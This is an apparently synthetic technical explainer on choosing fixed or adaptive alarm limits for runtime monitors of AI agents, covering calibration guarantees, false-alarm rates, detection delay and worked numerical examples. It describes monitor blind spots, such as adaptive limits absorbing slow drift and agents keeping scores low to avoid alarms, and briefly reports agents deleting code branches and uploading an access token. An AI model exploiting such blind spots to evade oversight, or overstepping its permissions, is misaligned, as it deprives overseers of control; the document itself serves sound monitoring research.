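# Fixed and adaptive alarm limits for monitoring AI agents, and staged rollback

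## What a monitor measures and what its limit decides

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step, for example by reading a message, calling a tool or running a command. A run is one execution of an agent on a task. A runtime monitor is a second program that follows the run as it happens. At each step, or over a batch of steps, it computes a deviation score, which measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from some reference. When the score passes a limit, the monitor raises an alarm or orders a review. The agent's operators have to choose this limit, and they can fix it before deployment or let it move with the agent's behaviour.

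Developers also test agents before release, but a controlled test covers only part of what an agent meets in use, and an agent can act differently when given the same instruction twice. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives both as reasons to keep measuring a system after release. This survey for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology draws on workshops whose participants asked for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or correction. It also lists baselines and thresholds among the gaps in current practice.

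### The monitoring loop

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) splits the monitoring loop into parts. An adapter attached to the agent's software emits an event when something visible happens, such as a tool request or a change to stored data. The monitor receives a filtered view of that event, updates its state and returns a verdict. A decision policy then maps the verdict to a reaction, such as allowing the operation, blocking it, asking a person or, in more serious cases, pausing the agent or rolling it back.

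The filtering limits what any monitor can detect. Ferrando proves that if a safe history and an unsafe one look identical after filtering, no monitor working from the filtered view can tell them apart. For example, if the view leaves out where a report is going, no choice of limit will let the monitor catch a report being sent to the wrong address.

A monitor can prevent an operation only if the adapter holds it until the monitor has returned a result, and some adapters only record operations. In the auto mode of Claude Code, a coding agent, a classifier judges each action before it runs. It is meant to prevent harms like those in Anthropic's log of past incidents, in which agents deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction or uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software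 goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so one limit applies to each action and another to the number of blocks. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents, in the version that IT Brief Australia described, reviews an interaction within 30 minutes of completion, assigns a category and a severity level, and passes suspicious cases to people. The monitor cannot stop the action it flags, but it can use the whole interaction as evidence.

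### Four scores and what each misses

The simplest scores count the calls to each tool in a reference period and in a recent batch, convert the counts to shares, and compute a distance between the two distributions. One common distance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each distribution with the average of the two. In bits, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no tool in common. If an agent's calls go from 75% safe, 20% borderline and 5% risky to 50%, 30% and 20%, the divergence is 0.06. *Agent Drift* (2026) uses a chi-squared statistic on tool frequencies over sliding windows for the same purpose, and adds an edit distance to compare the order of the calls.

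A score of this kind can detect changes that rules about single actions would miss. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) simulates 300 steps of an agent whose mix of tools drifts away from its mix at admission, while every call stays within the permitted set. But an unchanged agent does not score zero. *AgentMark* (2026) compares the behaviour of agents across repeated runs of the same tasks and reports an overall divergence of 0.18 on ToolBench, a tool-use benchmark, and 0.46 on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Those figures concern different distributions from the toy calculation above, so the comparison is loose, but variation of that size could plausibly hide a fourfold rise in risky calls. A single disastrous call to an everyday tool also hardly changes the average of a batch.

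A judge model can read that one call. It is a second language model that rates the risk of each step, which requires an extra model call every time. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge on 161 labelled prompts. It caught 55% of the failures and flagged 5% of the healthy cases. It caught every case in which the agent wandered off its goal, but only 18% of those in which corrupted content had entered the agent's context. A stronger judge may well do better, but a stronger model alone does not seem to be enough. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without any training on the task, to predict failure within the next three steps. It ranked the risky moments no better than a simple statistical detector based on counts of the agent's activities.

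Huang and colleagues' own score is the predicted probability that a run will fail within a chosen number of further steps. They train a small recurrent network on finished runs, each labelled only as a success or a failure. The network updates its estimate after every step, and the monitor alerts the first time the estimate reaches the limit. With the limit set for alarms on a nominal 10% of successful runs, the monitor caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. The labels don't record whether an agent broke a rule along the way. When the same team checked runs of a customer-service benchmark against five explicit rules for tool use, 21 of the 265 runs that the benchmark had counted as successes broke one. Training on outcomes alone does not train the score to rise when an agent breaks a rule but still reaches the right result.

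Dubey's score needs no failure labels. A model trained only on healthy runs predicts a vector of measurements for the next step (a numerical summary of the text, the uncertainty of the output, the type of action, the time taken). The surprise at step t is then

q_t = max over d of ((predicted x_d − actual x_d) / σ_d)²,

where x_d is one of the measurements and σ_d is its usual prediction error on healthy runs. Dubey averages this over several such models and accumulates it over the run. The resulting monitor caught 48% to 100% of the cases in which an agent repeated itself in a loop, depending on the dataset, but at most 20% of those in which the agent had received the wrong document. Its score also stayed flat through a run in which the agent made up a figure, because inventing a number disturbs none of the quantities the score depends on.

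Each of these numbers can be interpreted only in relation to a particular agent. Dubey calibrated the surprise monitor on one small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, and applied it to another, Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks and tools. On Llama, the monitor raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failing run scores above a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.53, barely better than chance. Recalibrating the monitor on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885.

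### One step, one run, a whole deployment

The reference for a score can be a rule about the current step, the rest of the same run, or a population of earlier runs. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, show how much this choice matters. They monitored 220 runs of an early-stage auditing agent. Within each run, they compared each document with the others by its z-score, the distance from the mean in standard deviations. Across runs, they compared each run with all the others, leaving it out of the mean so that an outlier could not inflate its own baseline.

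Checks within a run produced 10,136 of the 10,453 findings. Nearly all came from a single rule that fired about 46 times in every run, because the agent applied an invoice template to every type of document. Comparisons across runs produced only 97 findings, of which 23 were critical. The researchers had also planted errors in 100 of the document sets, but the monitors fired in the same pattern with and without them. The agent's defect was so uniform that it masked everything subtler. An outlier score has a related weakness, since a fault present in every run becomes part of the score's baseline.

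Over weeks of monitoring, the reference also becomes outdated as users bring new tasks and developers update models. A slow change may never look odd within any single run. Little research addresses these problems. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and related systems and found only 14 that dealt mainly with behaviour over time.

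### False alarms and detection delay

The false-alarm rate is how often a monitor alarms when nothing is wrong. It needs a unit: per step, per run, or per day or week. If a monitor has a false-alarm rate of p at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each normal step has a probability p of raising a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of n steps is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1% and n at 100, this is about 63%, so the monitor will interrupt most normal runs of that length. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a 5% rate becomes 23% over 5 opportunities for an alarm, 40% over 10 and 64% over 20. Without independence, the rate per run can lie anywhere from p up to n times p (or 100%, if that is smaller). It equals p when either every step in a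 run raises an alarm or none does, so a 1% rate per step remains 1% per run.

Even a good classifier's false positives add up over a long session. gu-log (2026), a blog relaying Anthropic's evaluation of auto mode, reports a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls. If errors on different calls were independent, a session of 100 calls would have a 33% chance of at least one wrong block. Under the same assumption, an operator who will tolerate a false alarm in 5% of 100-step runs needs a rate of about 0.05% per step.

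The rate also shows why a score that ranks cases well can still make a poor alarm. Gao tested a monitor that reads a model's internal activations on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain hidden hostile instructions. Its AUROC was 0.92, but with the limit set to allow 5% false alarms, counted over ten attempts at the same task, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The zero is a shaky estimate, because Gao had required at least 40 such cases in advance. For two of the monitors Gao tested, limits meant to give 10% false alarms gave 19% and 20% on the test data.

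Detection delay is the number of steps, or the time, between the start of a problem and the alarm. If the problem starts at step τ and the score first passes the limit at a later step τ̂, the delay is τ̂ − τ. Measuring it requires knowing τ, which is easy when researchers inject a fault but often a matter of opinion otherwise. How much delay an operator can tolerate depends on how soon runs end after a problem starts. In a set of 771 failed runs that Dubey took from another project, 61% ended within three steps of the onset and only 7% left nine steps or more. Some runs leave more time to respond. In one 20-step failure that Huang and colleagues trace, the first alert came at step 13. Early evidence tends to be weak, though. When *CatchBench* (2026) scores runs on their first quarter alone, one score reaches an AUROC of 0.74 and a simpler baseline reaches 0.63.

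For a given score, raising the limit lowers the false-alarm rate but lengthens the detection delay. One kind of limit can therefore look faster than another only because it allows more false alarms, so a comparison is fair only when both have the same false-alarm rate, measured in the same unit.

### A worked example

One artificial score makes such comparisons possible. A monitor computes it once per step. While the agent behaves normally, the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0.20 and standard deviation 0.05. Then, at a step the monitor does not know, one of three problems begins:

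- (a) the mean shifts to 0.25 and stays there, a change of one standard deviation;
- (b) the mean jumps to 0.45 and stays there, a change of five standard deviations;
- (c) the mean rises by 0.002 per step, so that it passes 0.25 after 25 steps and 0.45 after 125.

The noise keeps the same standard deviation throughout, and the operator knows the normal mean and standard deviation from earlier healthy runs. (A normal distribution allows scores below zero, but here the chance is about 3 in 100,000 per step.) A limit of 0.316 gives the 1% false-alarm rate per step from the calculation above. A limit of 0.364 reduces the share of 100-step runs with at least one false alarm to 5%. The mean in (b) is well above both limits, and the mean in (a) is below both.

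Many real scores are skewed, with a long tail of high values even in healthy runs. A limit three standard deviations above the mean has a false-alarm rate of 0.13% per step for a normal distribution, but 1.8% for an exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed. Boston and colleagues had this problem with measurements of time taken, and raised their limit for those scores from two standard deviations to three. The typical score can also change during a run. In the *AgentMark* measurements, repeated runs differed little at the first step (a divergence of 0.07 to 0.08) and more later, as their histories branched. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) warns that a score may depend systematically on the step number, which a single limit for all steps does not account for.

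Branching histories also make correlation likely, since an agent that has taken an unusual but harmless path will probably score high for several steps in a row. This positive correlation lowers the chance of a false alarm in 100 steps below 63% but makes the alarms cluster. The delays derived from the example are a guide to how the kinds of limit differ, and an operator would have to measure the actual figures on their own agent.

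A monitor can apply four kinds of limit to such a score. The operator sets a fixed limit before deployment and does not change it while the agent runs. With a moving baseline, the monitor recomputes its reference from the agent's recent scores and measures how far the current score deviates from it. A trend-aware limit depends on the score's rate of change as well as its current value. An accumulated-evidence rule adds up small deviations over time and compares the total with a fixed bound.

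## The case for a limit fixed in advance

One argument for a fixed limit is that other people can check it. After training the monitors, Gao chose the limits on a separate set of calibration cases, stored a cryptographic hash of them (a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the limits), and only then ran the test cases, once. Anyone with the saved scores can recompute every alarm. Gao's own audit found that the code raised an alarm when a score equalled the limit, although the proof behind the error guarantee covered only alarms for scores above it. Correcting this changed no decisions, but such a mistake is much easier to find when there is one limit. If the limit moves, an auditor also needs the update rule and the history of scores to work out which limit applied at a given step.

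An agent's behaviour can't shift a fixed limit. Suppose instead that a monitor keeps adjusting its limit so that it alarms on 1% of recent steps. If the agent's scores rise slowly, the limit rises with them and the monitor still alarms on 1% of steps, so a fault can go undetected. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) treats this as an inherent drawback of such monitors, because the mechanism that holds the false-alarm rate on target also absorbs slow change, whatever its cause. With a fixed limit, the same rise in scores would increase the alarm rate, and the operator could notice. An agent could still avoid alarms by keeping its scores low.

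The third argument is statistical. An operator can attach an error guarantee to a fixed limit without knowing how the scores are distributed.

### Calibrating on clean runs

The operator collects n runs in which nothing went wrong and notes the highest score in each. They sort these n maxima from largest to smallest and set the limit at the k-th largest. The monitor alarms when a score goes above the limit. If a new healthy run is comparable to the n clean ones, the chance that it raises a false alarm is at most

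k / (n + 1).

This follows from ranking the new run's highest score among those of the n earlier runs. If all n + 1 runs were produced in the same way, the new one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It exceeds the k-th largest of the earlier maxima only if it is among the top k of all n + 1, which has a probability of k/(n + 1), or less if scores tie. If the limit is the highest score from the n earlier runs, k is 1, so a 1% guarantee requires 1/(n + 1) to be at most 1%, which takes at least 99 clean runs.

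The scores don't have to follow a normal distribution, and the steps within a run don't have to be independent. The guarantee applies to whole runs, so the operator doesn't have to convert a rate per step into a rate per run. But the guaranteed rate is an average over all the sets of clean runs the operator might have collected. If a particular set happens to contain no high scores, the limit will be too low. With 99 independent clean runs and k = 1, there is a 37% chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 1%, and about a 5% chance that it exceeds 3%.

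An operator who wants more certainty can require the true rate to be at most α with 95% confidence. If the limit is set at the highest of the n maxima, the true rate exceeds α only if all n clean runs stay below the level that a share α of runs exceed. The chance of that is (1 − α)^n, so the operator needs enough runs to bring it down to 5%.

| Target false-alarm rate per run | Clean runs needed for an average guarantee | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence |
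|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

An operator with more clean runs than the minimum can set a lower limit. With 100 clean cases and a 5% target, the operator could use the fifth-largest maximum under the average guarantee, while Gao, working at 95% confidence, had to use the second-largest. On another benchmark, in which agents work in the web interface of a customer-management program, Gao had only 23 independent clean groups, too few even for a 10% target. The procedure therefore gave no usable limit, and the monitor raised no alarms.

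Both kinds of guarantee cover only false alarms, so a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies them. Huang and colleagues set limits for 10% false alarms on 48 trained versions of a monitor that assigns runs to a limited number of risk states. Twenty-five versions raised no alarm on any test run, because successful runs had reached the highest-risk state so often that raising an alarm at that state would have exceeded the target. One version, however, caught 83.7% of failures with 8.8% false alarms on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks.

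The runs used to set the limit must also be correctly labelled as clean. With k = 1, a single unnoticed bad run can set the limit. This is a realistic risk because an agent can break a rule along the way and still reach a result that counts as a success. Mislabelled runs raise the limit, so the monitor misses more bad runs but doesn't produce more false alarms. Collecting extra runs and using a larger k reduces the damage, because a few bad runs then only take up the top places in the ranking, above the run that sets the limit.

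### When new runs differ from the clean ones

The counting argument requires the new run to be exchangeable with the clean ones, meaning that reordering all n + 1 runs would not change how likely any set of results is. A new model breaks this assumption. Dubey's monitor, calibrated on one model, raised alarms on 75% of another model's healthy runs. New tools can also break the assumption, as can a change in what users ask for, even when the agent stays the same. Suppose 90% of an agent's tasks are routine, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per run, and 10% are difficult, with a rate of 5.5%. The overall rate is 1%, but it rises to 3% if difficult tasks grow to half of the total.

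In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested fixed alarm limits on robots controlled by models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. They calibrated the limits from the highest score in each clean run, using 14 splits of a simulated benchmark with 66 to 90 clean runs per split. On fresh attempts at familiar tasks, the false-alarm rate met the target in 57% to 71% of the splits. This is consistent with a guarantee that holds on average, since the measured rate will often exceed the target by chance. On unfamiliar tasks, the rate met the target in at most 21% of the splits, which chance is unlikely to explain.

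The same team tried a stricter procedure that also bounds missed detections and holds with 90% confidence. When it produced a limit, the false-alarm target held every time on familiar tasks and in 40% to 86% of cases on unfamiliar ones. It produced no limit for 4 to 7 of the 14 splits, depending on the target, so the operator at least learns before deployment that the monitor can't meet the requirements. The false-alarm targets tested were 10% to 50%, far looser than most operators of a busy agent would accept.

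Gao's results are similarly mixed. On two single-prompt benchmarks, the monitor that reads the model's activations had false alarm rates of 1.0% and 1.8% under limits meant to allow 5%. On AgentDojo, the calibration and test cases used different user tasks, and the same kind of monitor overshot its 10% target. Gao calculates that an overshoot at least that large would have a 0.17% chance of occurring if both sets came from the same distribution. An overall rate can also hide a high rate on one type of task. With the 5% limit, one monitor raised only two false alarms, both on tasks in the messaging app Slack, where its rate was 14%, compared with 2.7% overall. Two alarms are too few to conclude much from, but the guarantee would not rule out such a pattern.

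So the operator has to collect clean runs again whenever the model, the tools or the tasks change substantially. Collecting 99 or 299 runs each time can become expensive, particularly if developers update the model every few weeks.

### Risk-controlled limits on language-model output

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether a single fixed limit can compete with more elaborate monitors. At each step, a second model, the verifier, estimates the probability that the output so far is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a limit λ, which is the same at every step.

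They choose λ by risk control, which means calibrating it on labelled examples so that a chosen error rate stays below a target ε. One version controls the average rate. It takes the largest λ for which

(n / (n + 1)) · R̂(λ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where R̂(λ) is the share of n safe calibration outputs that would trigger an alarm. If j of them would, the left-hand side equals (j + 1)/(n + 1), so this is the clean-run rule again, with k = j + 1. The other version computes an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate and takes the largest λ that keeps the bound below ε. The true rate then stays under the target with a chosen probability 1 − δ. This gives a more cautious limit and usually needs more calibration data.

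The researchers tested both versions on wrong answers and on harmful content. For wrong answers, they monitored step-by-step solutions to problems from the MATH dataset, written by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and by Mistral 7B, which solved 26%. The verifier was a model trained to judge single steps. For harmful content, they used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model into misbehaving, with the Llama Guard classifier as verifier. They also used FineHarm, a set of single-turn exchanges, where the verifier was a small classifier trained to detect harm token by token. They compared both versions with the e-valuator, a sequential test that accumulates evidence over the steps, in one form with a theoretical bound and in another with a bound fitted to extra data.

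Both fixed limits kept false alarms within their guarantees. The e-valuator with the theoretical bound exceeded the 5% and 10% false-alarm targets on Mistral's solutions. It also caught the most wrong solutions when the target was low, though exceeding the target must have helped. The e-valuator with the fitted bound performed about as well as the cautious fixed limit. On FineHarm, the fixed limits caught nearly all the harmful outputs, more than the other methods did. On the provoked conversations, the fitted e-valuator did best, though detection stayed below 80% when Llama Guard was the verifier.

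The clearest difference was in speed. On the mathematics problems, the fixed limits raised their alarms about halfway through a wrong solution, and the e-valuators raised theirs much later. This gap is a bit hard to interpret because of how the researchers measured delay. They used the share of the output the monitor had processed before a correct alarm, not the time since the first error, and averaged it only over the failures each monitor caught. A monitor that catches some extra, difficult cases late will have a longer average delay, even if it is just as fast on the easy ones.

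The results depended heavily on the quality of the verifier. When the researchers replaced it with Mistral's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra computation to obtain, the share of wrong solutions caught at a false-alarm target of around 30% fell from over 90% to about 50%. The e-valuator also does not bound missed detections. An operator with labelled unsafe examples can do this with risk control, but will get more false alarms. The experiments are good evidence for using a fixed limit to monitor solutions and conversations when the verifier is strong, but weaker evidence for using one on agents that use tools over hundreds of steps, because no such agents were tested.

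### Limits that vary by step but stay frozen

*Dream2Discern* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts whether a team of language-model agents will fail at its task. The monitor has a separate limit for each step number, which allows for scores that normally rise or fall during a run without letting the limit respond to the agent.

The method converts each score from a set of successful runs into a percentile among all the scores at the same step. It then takes the highest percentile that each run reached and chooses a cut-off among these maxima, using the same ranking rule as for a single limit. The limit at each step is the score that corresponds to this cut-off. Once fewer than 20 successful runs remain, later steps reuse the last well-supported limit. A score of 0.6 might therefore raise an alarm at step 3, where successful runs rarely reach it, but not at step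 15, where they often do. After fitting, the limits stay the same in every run.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the 5% false-alarm level in the main experiments is only nominal, because the same runs supply both the percentiles and the cut-off. Those runs also come from the monitor's training data, and a monitor may give lower scores to successful runs it was trained on. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which deals with robots, uses 30% of the clean runs to set the limit's shape over time and the other 70% to set its height. This split restores the false-alarm guarantee for comparable runs, though the guarantee holds only approximately on new tasks.

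With its frozen limits, the larger *Dream2Discern* monitor classified 91.5% of 332 test runs correctly on a benchmark of mathematics, coding and tool use. The smaller one classified 90.3% of 216 runs correctly on StepShield, a safety benchmark whose test incidents came from templates absent from the training data. In one coding run, an agent replaced a correct median function with a maximum. The monitor predicted failure at that step, two steps before the environment reported a failed test. The training method probably explains more of this accuracy than the limits do, since rival trained monitors also used limits fitted at a nominal 5% and were less accurate.

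### The example with a limit of 0.35

In the worked example, a limit of 0.35 lies three standard deviations above the healthy mean. A healthy step exceeds it with probability 0.00135, so a false alarm occurs about once every 741 steps on average. The chance of at least one false alarm in a 200-step run is 1 − (1 − 0.00135)^200, or about 24%.

Problem (a) moves the mean to 0.25, two standard deviations below the limit. Each step then has a 2.3% chance of raising an alarm, and the average delay is about 44 steps, counting the first affected step as one. One time in ten, the delay is longer than 100 steps. Problem (b) moves the mean to 0.45, above the limit, and the monitor raises an alarm on the first affected step 98% of the time.

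In problem (c), the chance of an alarm grows as the mean rises. After j steps of drift, the limit is 3 − 0.04j standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying the chances of no alarm at each step gives a median delay of about 37 steps. By then the mean is 0.274, still well below the limit, but over that many steps there is about an even chance that noise has pushed at least one score above it.

Slowing the drift delays the alarm but does not prevent it. At a tenth of the speed, the median delay is about 160 steps, by which time the mean has reached only about 0.232. Some of these alarms are due to luck, since a healthy agent also has a 19% chance of a false alarm in 160 steps. But as long as the drift continues, an alarm becomes more likely at every step, because the limit does not rise with the scores.

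Moving the limit affects the three problems very differently:

| | Limit 0.30 | Limit 0.35 | Limit 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps per false alarm | 44 | 741 | about 31,600 |
| Chance of a false alarm in 200 steps | 99% | 24% | 0.6% |
| (a) Average delay, in steps | 6 | 44 | 741 |
| (b) Average delay, in steps | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| (c) Median delay, in steps | 15 | 37 | 62 |

For the sudden jump in (b), choosing the high limit nearly eliminates false alarms and adds only a fifth of a step of delay. It would be hard to do much better with any other kind of limit. For the small lasting shift in (a), no fixed limit works well. An operator who calibrated on 99 clean runs of 200 steps and set the limit at their highest score would typically get a limit close to 0.40. Even if (a) were present from the first step, that limit would catch it in only 24% of 200-step runs. Most of the evidence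 for (a) lies in a long series of slightly raised scores, and a monitor that checks each score separately does not use it.

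## The case for a limit that follows recent behaviour

A fixed limit of 0.35 catches the jump in problem (b) almost at once, but only while healthy scores stay where they were during calibration. If a developer rewrites the agent's prompt and the healthy mean rises from 0.20 to 0.30, the monitor raises a false alarm on 16% of healthy steps. If the mean falls to 0.10 instead, a later jump of five standard deviations takes it only to 0.35, and the monitor catches about half of the affected steps instead of 98%.

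Recalibrating a fixed limit after every change takes a fresh set of clean runs for each agent, and a moving baseline avoids that work. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends giving each agent its own baseline, built from two to four weeks of measurements. If operators never update it, the monitor will end up raising alarms every day. The guidance suggests weekly rolling windows for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or longer ones for stable agents, but gives no measurements to support this. It also recommends moving baselines for catching gradual drift, which is doubtful, because a slow rise can raise the baseline too and go undetected.

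In one study of payment fraud, the best fixed alert limit changed from month to month. Shen and Kurshan (2020), in *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems*, used about 724,000 credit-card transactions from 2016, each with a fraud score between 1 and 99. They compared eleven fixed limits, from 56 to 66, by the value of the fraud caught minus the value of the fraud missed. The best limit was 63 in March, 61 in May, 62 in June and 60 in September. When a limit was too low, alerts exceeded the simulated team's capacity of 500 a day, and the team dropped some that concerned real fraud. When it was too high, some fraud scored below the limit and raised no alert.

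Shen and Kurshan then trained a program to choose one of the eleven limits each hour. From October to December, its net savings were 5.3% higher than those of the best fixed limit. This is decent evidence that the best limit changes over time, but the choice of limit made only a modest difference, since three neighbouring fixed limits finished the period within 2% of one another. A moving baseline has only the scores, whereas the program also had the day's remaining capacity and the true outcome of 90% of alerts, which the simulation supplied within an hour.

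### Baselines computed from recent scores

The simplest baseline is a rolling mean. The monitor keeps the last w scores, computes their mean m_t and standard deviation s_t, and raises an alarm when the new score satisfies

S_t > m_t + k · s_t.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives an example with a 30-day window, in which an agent's response time has a mean of 200 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 15. With k = 3, the tolerance is 45 milliseconds, so a reading of 280 triggers an alert and a reading of 230 does not.

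A rolling standard deviation makes the limit rise faster as faulty scores enter the window. In problem (b), with w = 100 and k = 3, seven faulty scores move the mean only from 0.20 to about 0.22, but they raise the standard deviation from 0.05 to about 0.08. The limit is then 0.46, above the faulty agent's mean of 0.45. If the operator had held the standard deviation at 0.05, the limit would have needed 40 faulty scores to reach 0.45. With the rolling standard deviation, the limit reaches about 0.73 when faulty scores fill half the window, and a second, worse fault could go unnoticed.

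The exponentially weighted average needs no window. The monitor stores one number, the baseline B, and updates it at every step:

B(t) = λS(t) + (1 − λ)B(t − 1).

The monitor raises an alarm when the gap S(t) − B(t) exceeds a set amount. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the weight on old scores shrinks. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) uses a default of λ = 0.25 for a monitor of this kind, which gives the last eight scores 90% of the weight.

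Engineers also use this average to monitor systems other than AI agents, for the same reason. *TrackShield* (2026) describes a defence for software that tracks objects in video, where twelve objects would be unusual on a quiet road but normal at a busy junction. The defence learns each signal's normal level with an exponentially weighted average and excludes frames whose anomaly score is above the limit, so that an attack has less influence on the baseline.

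Leaving out suspicious scores makes a harmless change take much longer to enter the baseline, and it doesn't fully protect against a harmful change. If a monitor in the worked example admits only scores below 0.35, about one faulty score in 44 still passes after the jump in (b). Each one raises the baseline, and if the cut-off moves with the baseline, the next faulty score is more likely to pass.

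### A jump of five standard deviations

Take problem (b) with λ = 0.25, and keep the standard deviation at its known value of 0.05. Before the jump, the baseline is at 0.20 on average. Every step after it closes a quarter of the remaining distance to 0.45, so after n steps the expected gap is

0.75^n × 0.25.

That gives an expected gap of 0.188 at the first affected step and 0.141 at the second. If the alarm limit is three standard deviations of the score, or 0.15, the expected gap exceeds it only at the first step.

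Random noise makes this slightly less exact and also affects the comparison with a fixed limit. Because the current score is part of the baseline, the gap varies less than the score does, with a standard deviation of 0.04. A gap limit of 0.15 produces a false alarm about once in 11,000 steps, compared with once in 741 steps for the fixed limit of 0.35. Lowering the gap limit to 0.12 makes the two false-alarm rates roughly equal.

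| Steps since the jump, counting the first affected step as one | Expected gap | Chance of an alarm, gap limit 0.15 | Chance of an alarm, gap limit 0.12 | Chance of an alarm, fixed limit 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.188 | 83% | 95% | 98% |
| 2 | 0.141 | 41% | 70% | 98% |
| 3 | 0.105 | 13% | 36% | 98% |
| 5 | 0.059 | 1% | 7% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.03% | 0.4% | 98% |

The fault sets off about 2.3 alarms on average with a gap limit of 0.12, and 1.4 with a limit of 0.15, however long it lasts. With the 0.15 limit, about 7% of such faults never set off an alarm.

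If the jump came from a harmless update, this is what the operator wants. Over a 200-step run, the fixed limit would raise about 195 alarms, and it would keep doing so in every later run until somebody changed it. The moving baseline raises one or two and then stops. But it does the same if the agent has started doing something harmful and carries on. That may be enough if someone investigates the first alarm, but if they miss it or dismiss it as noise, no later alarms will remind them.

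Choosing a different λ doesn't solve this. With λ = 0.02, the expected gap stays above 0.15 for 25 steps, which gives people longer to notice a fault but also makes the false alarms after an update last longer. The monitor receives the same scores after a fault as after an update, so it can't treat them differently. The small shift in (a) is harder to detect than it was under a fixed limit. Its expected gap starts at 0.0375 and shrinks, so the chance of an alarm never exceeds about 2% per step at the matched limit and soon returns to the healthy rate.

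### Adjusting the limit to hold an alarm rate

A third kind of rule drops the baseline and moves the limit itself. The operator picks a target alarm rate α, say 1% of steps. If q_t is the limit at step t, and e_t is 1 when the monitor raises an alarm and 0 when it doesn't, the update is

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(e_t − α),

where η sets the size of the adjustments. An alarm raises the limit by η(1 − α), and a quiet step lowers it by ηα. With α = 1% and η = 0.05, the limit goes up by 0.0495 after an alarm and down by 0.0005 otherwise, so one alarm balances 99 quiet steps.

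The rule is stable because these adjustments, on average, move the alarm rate towards α. Let p(q) be the chance of an alarm when the limit is q. The expected change in the limit is η(p(q) − α). If alarms are too frequent, this is positive, so the limit rises and alarms become rarer. If they are too rare, the limit falls and alarms become more frequent.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) introduced an early version, which adjusts a confidence level after each step and derives the limit from it. The appeal is a guarantee that needs no clean runs. A theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers any sequence of scores between 0 and some maximum B, however the agent changes. If the starting limit is in the same range, the alarm rate over T steps differs from α by at most

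(B + η) / (ηT).

With B = 1 and η = 0.05, the bound is 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 0.2 after 10,000. However, the theorem bounds the rate of all alarms, both true and false.

### A reversed sign

Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, applies this kind of update to the limit of a detector that accumulates evidence about groups of interacting agents. The paper prints the update in two forms that contradict each other. The pseudocode adds η(alert − α) to the limit, which is the stable rule. The theoretical section has

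h_{t+1} = h_t + η_t(1{S_t < h_t} − α),

where the term in braces counts as 1 when the score S_t is below the limit h_t, and as 0 otherwise. This raises the limit after a quiet step and lowers it after an alarm, which is the wrong way round.

If a developer implemented the theorem as printed, with the paper's overall alert budget of α = 5%, the limit would climb by 0.95η_t on almost every step when alarms are rare. Alarms would become rarer still, and eventually the monitor would raise none. If alarms started out on more than 95% of steps, the limit would fall until the monitor raised one on every step. The recursion in the appendix has the same fault, since it subtracts a multiple of the excess alarm rate where it should add one. This is probably a slip in the notation, because Alqithami explains in words that the limit should rise when alarms are too frequent. Reversing the sign restores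 the stable rule.

The pseudocode also shrinks η_t over time as t^(−0.6), from 0.04 at step 200 to 0.01 at step 2,000, so the limit gradually behaves more like a fixed one. It therefore adapts more slowly to late changes, whether they are faults or harmless.

Alqithami tested the detector on simulated agents that share a limited resource or pay into a common fund. In some runs, 5% or 10% of the agents turned hostile at step 200. The median detection delay was 71 steps, and a quarter of the delays were longer than 177. The theoretical section gives a conflicting median of nine steps. None of the eight comparison systems used the same detector with a fixed limit, so the experiments can't show whether moving the limit made detection faster or slower.

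### Why a steady alarm rate says little about the agent

Operators often treat the number of alarms per week as a sign of how an agent is doing. Once the monitor adjusts its limit to keep that number constant, the count no longer works this way. *The Price of Self-Calibration* derives how much evidence remains. If a lasting fault raises every score by δ, the total number of extra alarms it ever causes is within one of

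δ / η.

In problem (b), δ is 0.25. With η = 0.05, the fault causes five more alarms than a healthy agent would, mostly within the first 15 or 20 steps. By then the limit has risen from around 0.32 to around 0.57. The alarm rate returns to 1%, and the faulty agent can run for months with a normal-looking alarm count.

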